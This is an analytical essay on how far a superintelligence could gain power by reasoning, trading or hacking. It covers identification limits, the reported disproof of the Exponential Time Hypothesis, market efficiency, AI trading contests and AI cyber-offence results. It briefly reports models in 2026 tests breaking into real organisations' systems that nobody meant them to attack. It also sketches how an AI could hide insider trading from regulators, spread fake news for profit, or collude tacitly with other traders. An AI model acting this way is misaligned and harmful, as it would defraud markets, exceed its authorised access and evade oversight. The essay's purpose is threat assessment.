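Some questions remain unanswered no matter how much data anyone collects. Economists call these identification problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains them using missing data as an example.

In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of those who responded supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4%. If we assume nothing about the people who did not respond, Trump's support among everyone could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling ten times as many people would not narrow this range unless a larger share responded. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who do not respond have the same preferences as similar people who do.

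Nobody comparing medical treatments can observe what would have happened to a patient who had taken the other drug. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, and their doctors chose which of two drugs each patient took. The number who would have recovered if everyone had taken drug A is at least the number who took it and recovered, and at most that number plus everyone who took drug B.

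| | Patients who took it | Recovered | Recoveries if all 1,000 had taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 600 | 300 | 300 to 700 |
| Drug B | 400 | 240 | 240 to 840 |

Drug B has the better recovery rate, 60% against 50%, but doctors may have given it to healthier patients. The ranges of possible true recovery rates for the two drugs overlap so much that either drug could be far better. Records of a million patients with the same percentages would give the same overlap.

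The hospital still has to choose a drug, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Under maximin, it would choose the option with the best worst case, which is drug A, because at least 300 patients would recover. Under minimax regret, it would choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Giving everyone A could mean up to 540 fewer recoveries, if B would have cured 840 and A cures only 300. Giving everyone B could mean at most 460 fewer, so the hospital would choose B. A superintelligence could do these sums instantly, but it would not learn from them which drug is better. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theorists have no agreed way to choose between such rules.

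Extra knowledge can settle the question. Suppose the hospital had good reason to believe that each drug's cure rate among patients who did not take it would be within ten percentage points of its rate among those who did. Drug A would then cure between 460 and 540 of the 1,000 patients, and drug B between 540 and 660, so B could not be worse. The hospital could not get this belief from the records alone and would need other information, such as how the doctors chose each patient's drug. It could also assign the drugs at random in a new trial, although real trials have missing data too, because some patients stop taking the drug or drop out.

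When several explanations fit the data equally well, a common rule is to prefer the simplest. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical ideal of machine intelligence that applies this rule. AIXI considers every world that a computer could simulate, treats simpler worlds as more probable, rules out those that conflict with its observations, and acts to get the highest expected reward. No other agent gets more reward on average across all these worlds when simpler ones are given more weight. No real computer could run AIXI exactly. Even AIXI would have to experiment, because it would not know in advance which world it was in.

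Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler worlds are more probable. Their example is climate science, which has only one history to learn from. Several models fit that history reasonably well but give very different forecasts, and the simplest may not be the most credible. A superintelligence that always trusted the simplest model would have a definite forecast, but that forecast might be wrong.

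Dominitz and Manski also doubt that machine learning, as practised today, will outdo people at finding credible assumptions. In the research they reviewed, programs usually filled gaps with invented values, on the assumption that missing data resemble collected data. They accept that AI may one day find a better approach that no human can currently imagine. Their doubts about AI are a forecast, and a weaker argument than their mathematics, which applies to every mind. An AI that had read every study of how doctors choose drugs might well make better assumptions than a statistician and identify which missing records to look for.

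### Problems that take too many steps

Sometimes all the information is available, but working out the answer takes too long. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows as a problem gets larger. One of its standard examples is 3-SAT, a puzzle about on-off switches. Each rule lists positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its listed position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains that many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can be written in this form.

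Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. With 300 switches, there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a clever method from 1985 in which each extra switch multiplies the work by about 1.62 instead of 2. For 100 switches, this reduces the work from roughly 10³⁰ steps to about 10²¹, but the work still grows exponentially.

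A method is polynomial if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A polynomial method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. No one knows whether such a method exists, a question called P versus NP.

Some critics have concluded that superintelligence would make little difference. If a computer tries every setting of a set of on-off switches, one that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more switches in the same time. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes the critics' argument that most of the important problems are this hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. On this argument, its rewards would also be only slightly larger, which would matter little in the long run.

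Gwern considers every step of this argument doubtful. Complexity results usually describe the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is extremely hard in the worst case, yet mathematicians have found the exact answer for one set of 85,900 cities. An approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007, a route through 1,904,711 cities was known to be within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

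It may also be possible to replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Similarly, spies can often read strongly encrypted messages by stealing the key.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, thought some mathematical problems were so hard that the people working on them would never run out of work. Gwern replied that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same sense, and computers still beat people at both. To win, a player needs to find better moves than the opponent, not perfect ones.

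### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some supposed limits on computation are only conjectures. Gwern warned that a conjecture most experts believed could turn out false in a way that made problems easier. This happened in October 2026 to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis stated that every method for solving 3-SAT has a running time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

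OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October that their AI models had proved it false. Both models had found a faster method ten days earlier, Anthropic's without any human input, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Each company also produced a proof that the software Lean checked step by step. For a puzzle with n switches, the new methods need at most about

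2^(c × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)) steps

where c is a constant. Under the hypothesis, the exponent had to grow at least in proportion to n. Here n is multiplied by log log n ÷ √(log n), which gets closer and closer to zero as n grows. A simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which Cook quotes, expresses the result differently. For any positive number ε, however small, there is a method whose number of steps grows no faster than about 2^(εn).

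The improvement grows extremely slowly with the number of switches. With natural logarithms, the multiplier is about 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.63 for a trillion, and the constant c can easily cancel this small gain. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every setting only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches. Nobody will ever write down a puzzle that large, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

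The result therefore matters for theory but has no direct practical use. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one, often to show that some other problem must be hard. Those conclusions now need new support. P versus NP is still open because the new methods, though faster than exponential, are slower than polynomial. Unlike theorems such as Turing's, other conjectured limits on computation could also be disproved, and a disproof might lead to a practical method.

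### Predicting better than an opponent

These limits would do little to protect us if a superintelligence only had to outperform us. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, as long as they had better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

A small advantage in each round can also become a large one over many rounds. Gwern calculated that Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, would be expected to score 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that is its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%. A player with only a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

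This calculation requires many rounds, and luck in one round must not affect the next. A shipping company plans thousands of routes a day, and its profit may be only a few per cent of revenue, so cutting the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes could give it a major advantage over its rivals. But a war or a coup may happen only once, and a side with a 55% chance of winning a single decisive contest still has a 45% chance of losing it.

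Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a person who chooses each move by rolling a die will on average win as often as they lose, even against a superintelligence. A navy could choose its submarines' patrol routes the same way. But random choices can only hide what the other side has not yet observed, so they would not protect a submarine that the superintelligence had already found.

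Another way to get around the limits of prediction is to control events. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they can build houses that are comfortable in any weather. Gwern cites Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture from about 1950, in which John von Neumann said that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. The reasoning was sound in principle, since a small push to an unstable system can have large effects, but more than 70 years later nobody can steer a storm.

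Controlling a chaotic system takes precise knowledge of its state and frequent corrections. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep returning it to places where the next shot is easy to control. Sotala notes that Kahneman and Klein thought poker and warfare were partly like this, since good moves reliably improve the chances of success even though the outcomes are very uncertain.

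Such control is harder when an opponent resists it. An opponent who observes the system more often, or acts on it faster, may cancel each push with much less intelligence than it took to plan. A technician beside a machine can switch it off in a second, even if a distant planner spent weeks arranging for it to run. A superintelligence that lost contact with a chaotic system would also soon lose the ability to steer it, because the errors in its last measurements would keep growing.

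## Could a superintelligence beat the financial markets?

Predictions about a share price affect the price itself, because people who expect it to rise buy the share, and their buying pushes the price up. To get rich by trading, a superintelligence would have to predict prices better than thousands of well-paid rivals, and then profit from its predictions before its own orders moved prices so far that no profit was left.

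### Why prices are hard to beat

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he enjoys Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of it, the shares might cost a dollar. The first hedge fund to learn of the game could then profit from it only once, because the fund would keep buying until the price caught up.

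The efficient market hypothesis generalises this. A speaker quoted by Knowledge at Wharton summarised it as the view that share prices immediately incorporate all available information. Economists distinguish a weak version, in which prices reflect all the information in past prices, a semi-strong version, which adds all other public information, and a strong version, which also adds private information. If the semi-strong version is true, a machine that reads every newspaper and company report will earn no more than a fair reward for the risks it takes.

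Under the efficient-market hypothesis, prices can be poor forecasts as long as nobody can tell which way they are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think you cannot beat the market in most stocks most of the time, although some of their friends made good money by foreseeing the effects of the COVID lockdowns. Prices may contain errors that almost no human can find but a superintelligence could.

Some pricing errors must remain if finding them costs money. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), using a model of one risky asset. Traders can pay a fee to learn part of the asset's return, and the rest is unknowable. Those who pay buy more when the news is good, which raises the price, so everyone else can learn something from the price for free. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay the fee,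 and the price would then reveal nothing, which would make paying worthwhile again. The market can settle only where the price reveals part of what the informed traders know and random changes in supply hide the rest.

As long as some traders pay and others do not, the model settles where

uncertainty after seeing the price ÷ uncertainty after paying the fee = e^(2ac)

Here uncertainty is the variance of the return, c is the fee, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, a trader who only watches the price faces about 10.5% more variance than one who pays the fee. If the fee falls by 90%, the difference falls to about 1%. Cheap AI analysis should therefore make prices more informative and analysis less profitable.

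This result assumes that anyone can buy the same information for the same fee. If only a superintelligence understood something, it would have no rivals to compete away its profit. But it would still have to trade to make that profit, and large orders are expensive.

### How size limits profit

A fund that wants $100 million of a company's shares will not find enough sellers at the current price. It splits the order into small pieces, and the price drifts upwards as it buys. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) describes a pattern that many studies have found since the 1980s, in which the drift grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports it with data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found it in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. A simple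 version is

average cost = daily volatility × √(order ÷ daily volume)

Suppose a trader knows that a share is 1% too cheap. Its price typically moves by 2% a day, and investors trade $1 billion of it daily. Buying $10 million, or 1% of the volume, costs 0.2% on average and leaves a profit of $80,000. Buying $250 million costs the full 1% and earns nothing. The best order is about 11% of the day's volume, where trading costs take two-thirds of the edge and the trader keeps about $370,000. In general,

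largest profit = 4/27 × daily volume × edge³ ÷ volatility²

| Error in the price | Best order | Largest profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | $370 |
| 1% | $111 million | $370,000 |
| 2% | $444 million | $3.0 million |
| 10% | $11.1 billion | $370 million |

Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge raises profit eightfold. This favours a trader who is much better than everyone else. The small pricing errors that ordinary traders find are worth almost nothing, while a machine that could find a few dozen 10% errors a year would earn billions. It could spread each purchase over months, since *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that, except for small orders, an order's effect on the price hardly depends on how long it takes to complete. Costs may also be lower than the formula predicts. Vasaikar's estimates for Apple are about one-third to two-thirds of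 the formula's, and halving the cost would quadruple the profit.

However, the formula is least reliable for the largest trades. *Co-impact* (2018), an analysis of institutional orders, found that the square-root law works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. Trading on the 2% error in the table would take an order of 44% of a day's volume, and trading on the 10% error would take eleven days' volume. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a US company must also disclose the stake, and other investors can then copy the purchase. Pricing errors of 10% are rare in heavily traded shares because so many people are looking for them.

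Even a trader with perfect foresight could make only limited profits. By the same formula, if daily price changes follow a bell curve, a trader who knew each one in advance would earn an average of about $4.7 million a day from this share. That is more than $1 billion a year from a single company, and there are hundreds of such companies. But the trader would account for nearly half of all trading and would always be right, so other investors would soon refuse to trade, or would copy its orders so quickly that it could no longer buy cheaply.

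### What the best human traders earn

The best evidence that someone can beat the market for decades is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. Its computers made millions of short-lived bets, so the fund could profit from a very small edge. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, reportedly said that the bets were right only 50.75% of the time.

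Medallion could not grow enough to take over the financial system. Reinvesting $10 billion at 66% a year for a decade would have produced about $1.6 trillion. Instead, Renaissance kept the fund at roughly $10 billion, paid out the profits and closed it to almost everyone except its own staff. The firm's larger funds for outside investors used slower strategies and did much worse. In 2020, Medallion gained 76% while the main outside fund lost about a fifth of its value.

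Bridgewater, a much larger hedge fund firm, hit a similar limit. 杨 reports in *桥水改革初见成效，旗舰基金创历史佳绩，两大长期股东却折价离场* that the firm's flagship fund had grown too big to exploit brief inefficiencies and had earned little for a decade. New management shrank the fund, and it gained a record 34% in 2025. But Bridgewater reorganised its teams and spent more on AI at the same time, so the smaller size may not fully explain the gain.

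High-frequency traders make money from speed. When a share's price moves on one exchange, offers on another are briefly out of date, and the first trader to respond takes them. The economists Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using 43 days of London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade. There was about one race a minute for each large company's shares. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and was worth a couple of pounds. Six firms won more than 80% of the races. The researchers estimated that such races in shares were worth about $5 billion a year worldwide.

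Light travels only 1.5 to 3 kilometres in 5 to 10 microseconds, so the length of a trader's cable matters more in these races than how well the trader reasons. A superintelligence could design faster chips and win more of the races, but it could earn little more than $5 billion a year from them.

### Language models as traders

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can trade. The start-up Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which leading models traded real money without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reviews the contest's first two rounds. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a similar contest in currencies. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) records the behaviour of thousands of AI traders that members of the public had set up.

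Other studies used simulated money. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replayed the Chinese stock market with company names and dates hidden, and *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) gives the headline returns. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three periods of the US market. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed the simulated account of a system that combined language models with fixed trading rules.

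| Test | Money and period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | Real, 17 days in October and November 2025 | Other models | 2 of 6 models made money; Qwen gained 22%, GPT-5 lost about 60% |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | Real, two weeks from November 2025 | Other models | 6 of 32 accounts made money; about a third of the capital was gone |
| HKU Business School, currencies | Live prices, six weeks from April 2026 | Other models | From a 9.9% gain (Qwen) to a 15.1% loss (DeepSeek) |
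| Barton and colleagues, cryptocurrency | Mostly simulated, June to August 2026 | Human retail traders | 15% of AI traders were ahead over a week, against 53% of people |
| Zhu and colleagues, Chinese shares | Simulated, January 2024 to April 2026 | Share index, up 36.9% | Qwen gained 85.3%, Kimi lost 24.2% |
| Wang, US shares | Simulated, 2020, 2022 and 2026 | Market and investment styles | None of 91 runs showed significant skill |
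| Jia and colleagues, US shares | Simulated, March to August 2026 | S&P 500 fund, up 14.4% | Gained 34.5%, with a larger fall along the way |

Many of the losses came from trading too often or betting too much. In the second Alpha Arena round, a Grok model got the best result with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Barton and colleagues found that their AI traders borrowed just as heavily to bet on volatile assets as on stable ones. About 43% of the traders' positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss.

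Bet size matters even to a trader who sees the news a day early. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) gave AI models front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with any mention of market moves removed. The best model, a version of Claude, correctly predicted the direction of shares and bonds 68% of the time. In an earlier round of the game, 120 people with financial training broke even on average, and about a sixth of them lost everything.

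A version of Gemini gained an average of 8.3% a day in this game and still lost about half its money. Its returns had a standard deviation of 53.3% a day, and large losses do more damage than equal gains repair. Long-run growth is roughly

average return − ½ × variance = 0.083 − ½ × 0.533² ≈ −0.06

or a loss of about 6% a day. When the researchers told the models to read their book on the subject first, Gemini made much smaller bets and finished 30% ahead. A superintelligence would hardly need telling, so these losses are poor evidence of what it could do. The 68% is more informative. Knowing tomorrow's news still leaves a lot of doubt about tomorrow's prices.

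### Telling skill from luck

The blog Flat Circle compared 11 AI trading contests, according to ThinkAdvisor. At least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Even if six traders chose their trades by tossing coins, there would be a 98% chance that at least one made a profit. DeepSeek came second in the first Alpha Arena round and last in the currency contest.

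Investors often judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of safe cash divided by the volatility of returns. A rough test for luck is

t = yearly Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

where a value of 2 or more is unlikely to be chance. A respectable fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach it. A 17-day contest could confirm the skill only of a trader with a ratio above 9, which is far better than almost any fund achieves.

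Wang measured the role of luck by running the same model several times. Two runs that differed only in their random numbers ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Wang also estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what anyone could have earned by holding the same broad kinds of shares. No alpha was significant, and those broad holdings accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than every model. Zhu and colleagues found similar results in China, where one model had a stock-picking alpha near zero and the other nine had negative alphas.

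A model can also do well in a test on past prices by remembering what happened. One model in Zhu and colleagues' study called a company a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more of it. When the researchers hid the name and showed the same numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 attempts. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna only companies' names and the dates of their earnings announcements. The model was right about the direction of the share price for 59.2% of announcements made before its training data ended and 53.3% of later ones.

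Small errors in timing can also produce false profits. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good news about the company and bets against it after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date. But many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed. When the simulation used their exact publication times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

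The 34.5% gain that Jia and colleagues report is harder to interpret. It covers less than six months, and the account used fixed rules as fallbacks, so the language models may not have produced the gain. Investors who simply ask a chatbot for advice have also gained little so far. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected recommendations day by day, so the models could not have remembered later prices from their training data, and found no significant abnormal returns. The models mostly recommended companies that were in the news. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, describe recurring mistakes such as financial misconceptions and the use of outdated data.

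General ability has not carried over well to trading. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models on live share prices and betting markets, and found little connection between their ordinary test scores and their financial results. Unlike a mathematics problem, a market gets harder as models improve, because the opponents improve too.

None of this rules out a lasting edge for AI. Wang tested small and medium-sized models, and public contests lack the private data and fast execution of a hedge fund. Public evidence is also biased toward failures. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, told readers of his blog to expect silence when AI trading starts to work, because a working strategy earns more than publicity.

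### If every side has strong AI

Suppose ten AI traders notice the 1% error in the earlier example, instead of just one, and each places the order that earns it the most, given the other nine orders. By the same formula, they buy 23% of the day's volume between them and make a combined profit of about $108,000, or less than $11,000 each. A single trader would make $370,000. With a hundred traders, the combined profit is about $12,000.

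A superintelligence's trading profits would therefore depend more on its lead over the next-best machine than on its lead over humans. If several firms had similar systems, prices would become very accurate and nobody would earn much by trying to beat the market. Ordinary investors would benefit, since they could buy at a fair price without doing any research.

Similar systems can also make the same mistakes. The researcher Irene Aldridge, quoted in ifeng's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), warned that people who rely on a few similar models will receive similar advice, which could make markets more volatile. In one of the systems that Barton and colleagues studied, every account used the same language model, and 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. A trader that could predict such behavior could easily exploit it, much as Wang, Gleave and colleagues' otherwise weak Go programs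 beat KataGo. Widespread use of weaker AI could therefore give a superintelligence more opportunities to profit.

The ten traders could also earn more by buying less. If they bought only 11% of the volume in total, they could share the full $370,000. It would normally be illegal for people to agree to do this, but experiments suggest that learning algorithms can reach a similar result without any agreement.

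In the first well-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues simulated competing shops whose programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The threat of this punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

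Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders all had private information about an asset's value and learned how aggressively to trade on it. They came to trade cautiously, so prices revealed less of that information and they all earned more. When there was little random trading, an unusual price movement showed that one of them had traded too much, and the others punished it by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot of random trading, they could not detect cheating, but they still became cautious because they rarely repeated aggressive orders that had lost money through bad luck.

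Both experiments used simple programs, long training and a fixed set of competitors. In a real market, a new firm could enter and trade on what the others were holding back. Only the punishment strategy resembles intelligent cooperation, since the other resulted from a mistake that a better learner would not make. But systems that understood the situation could work out the advantage of holding back without millions of practice rounds. Authorities enforcing competition law usually look for evidence of an agreement, and there would be none in this case.

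### Would the profits buy power?

A superintelligence that started with $10 million and earned Medallion's 66% a year would need nearly 14 years to reach $10 billion. If it could multiply its money tenfold each year, it would need only three. After that, the size of the market would slow it down. To earn $100 billion a year from 10% pricing errors, it would have to make about 270 trades like the one in the table and buy about $3 trillion of assets in total, which would be hard to keep secret.

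Medallion took three decades to earn $100 billion, an amount the United States spends on its armed forces in less than two months. Trading profits alone are therefore unlikely to let anyone outspend a large country. They might still pay for computers, laboratories and employees, and a plan that needed only a few billion dollars would not require record profits. However, sellers can refuse to do business, and a government can freeze an account.

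An AI would also need someone to open that account. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that Scalable Capital lets customers connect assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, but customers must approve every trade, and the assistants cannot withdraw money. Some cryptocurrency exchanges make fewer checks but offer much less to buy. A human accomplice could get around the rules at any bank.

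### Moving events, manipulation and private information

Investors can profit from events they cause without having to forecast them, and much of this is legal. Activist investors, for example, buy part of a badly run company, press for changes and profit if the shares rise. A superintelligence that had invented a better battery could buy shares in the firm that would make it, since the law generally allows investors to trade on their own plans. These profits could be far larger than those from spotting small pricing errors, but they depend on the battery working and on people agreeing to build it.

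Causing harm for profit is a crime, and the trades can help expose the culprit. In 2017, a man bombed the team bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay out if the club's shares fell. The unusual purchase helped investigators find him, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Manipulators try to move an asset's price without changing what it is worth. In spoofing, a trader places large orders, waits for others to react and cancels the orders before anyone can accept them. JPMorgan Chase paid $920 million in 2020 to settle accusations of spoofing in metals and government bonds. False news also moves prices, though briefly. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. A superintelligence could invent more convincing stories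 and trade before releasing them. Exchanges can respond by halting trading or cancelling trades, and they keep a record of every order.

A superintelligence's most dependable advantage may be private information. Investors may legally count cars in satellite photographs or buy records of card payments, and a superintelligence could learn more from such data than anyone else. Trading on a company's secrets is usually illegal if the trader stole them or got them from someone who had a duty to keep them. Regulators look for people who repeatedly buy just before good news, so a superintelligence that traded on stolen secrets would have to spread small trades over many accounts and deliberately take some losses to avoid notice.

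Criminals have already made large sums this way without superhuman ability. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into three companies that distribute press releases and stole more than 100,000 announcements before publication. Traders working with them made over $100 million before US authorities brought charges. Because the traders could read companies' results early, they didn't need to predict them better than the market did.

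## Could it break into any computer system?

The hackers who stole those press releases had to break into three companies' computers, not predict prices better than other traders, and AI is much better suited to hacking than to trading. An attacker can copy a program, try thousands of inputs on the copy in seconds and see at once whether any of them worked, while a drug company may wait years to find out whether a drug works.

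Finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, is also worth more than finding an edge in the market. A trader's edge shrinks with every purchase, but a vulnerability may give access to every machine that runs the faulty version, and it keeps working until somebody notices and fixes it.

Machines were already cheaper and faster than people at much of this work in 2025. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tool with human experts on 54 challenges from hacking contests. The tool cost $109, against an estimated $17,218 for the humans' time, and finished in an eleventh of the time. Most of the saving came from the easiest challenges. On the hardest group, the tool was slower, taking 4 hours 47 minutes against the humans' 3 hours 5 minutes.

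### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Newer models have surpassed those results. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 50,000 sources in *SoK* and concluded that by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human help. The agents have since become more accurate. Independent firms checked 1,752 findings by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them, including flaws in code that experts had examined for years.

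OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the company's automated system confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. The system also drafted patches for them, at a total cost of $1.2 million. The flaws all came from a single run. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and adds that OpenAI has not released the model.

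Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. To test the rest, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, practice networks that a model must take over step by step. In spring 2026 a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

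AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest one that any model has solved, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers planted no route in. AISI reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results.

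Real products are still harder than ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the security company tested the model on real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three groups. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. During tests in 2026, models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, broke into real organisations' systems that nobody had meant them to attack.

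Such abilities spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an open-weight model that matched what Anthropic's Mythos 5 could do in June on three new ranges.

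### Does every system have a way in?

A break-in succeeds only if a usable flaw exists and the attacker can find it, reach it and use it before the defenders fix it. If each of these four conditions had a 90% chance of being met given the ones before, the attack would succeed about 66% of the time. People who expect a superintelligence to break into anything usually argue that every complex system contains a flaw that leads to control and that a clever enough attacker would find it, which addresses only the first two conditions.

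An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether it needs one particular system or will settle for any of them. An attacker with a 1% chance against each of 1,000 companies has a 99.996% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes are independent, but still only a 1% chance against a company it picks in advance. A superintelligence that wanted money or computing power could therefore look for the weakest target, but it wouldn't have that option if it had to disable a specific alarm.

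There is very strong evidence that large programs contain flaws, though a very small program may have none. Developers used to fix about 500 vulnerabilities in each release of the Linux kernel, and in 2026 the number rose to nearly 2,000 (TechSpot, 2026). Lbath and colleagues looked at severe flaws that inspectors had missed for at least ten years. Among flaws of known age, people reported these 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. There is no sign yet in the records that the supply of flaws is running out, although an older study found that it had declined in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited it for years.

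Greater intelligence probably helps most with finding flaws, and OpenAI reports that stronger models found more of them in Linux. But an attacker needs something to search. Anyone can read Linux's source code and test a copy in private, whereas a bank's own payment software may run only on the bank's machines, where each failed attempt could set off an alarm. A superintelligence could guess a lot about such software from similar programs, but it could check those guesses only on the real system.

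Many flaws also can't be exploited from outside the machine. All 948 of OpenAI's Linux flaws were local, so an attacker would first have to get onto the machine some other way, perhaps by deceiving an employee. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, a message to a security mailing list, Sultan (2026) assessed 481 newly published kernel vulnerabilities and found that none generally justified an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups. That assessment may understate the danger from a very capable attacker, who could combine several flaws that are harmless individually.

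The last step depends on time, and attackers have often had plenty of it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that attacks through flaws unknown to the software's makers went on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. An intruder who only copies files can go unnoticed for that long. But one who wants to run the system against its owners' wishes will eventually do something they notice, and they can then disconnect or rebuild the machine.

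### The race to patch

The offence-defence balance describes whether a given gain in skill or spending helps attackers or defenders more. In computing, much of the same AI helps both sides, since a program that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. Owners can search for flaws before they release the software, and one fix can protect every user.

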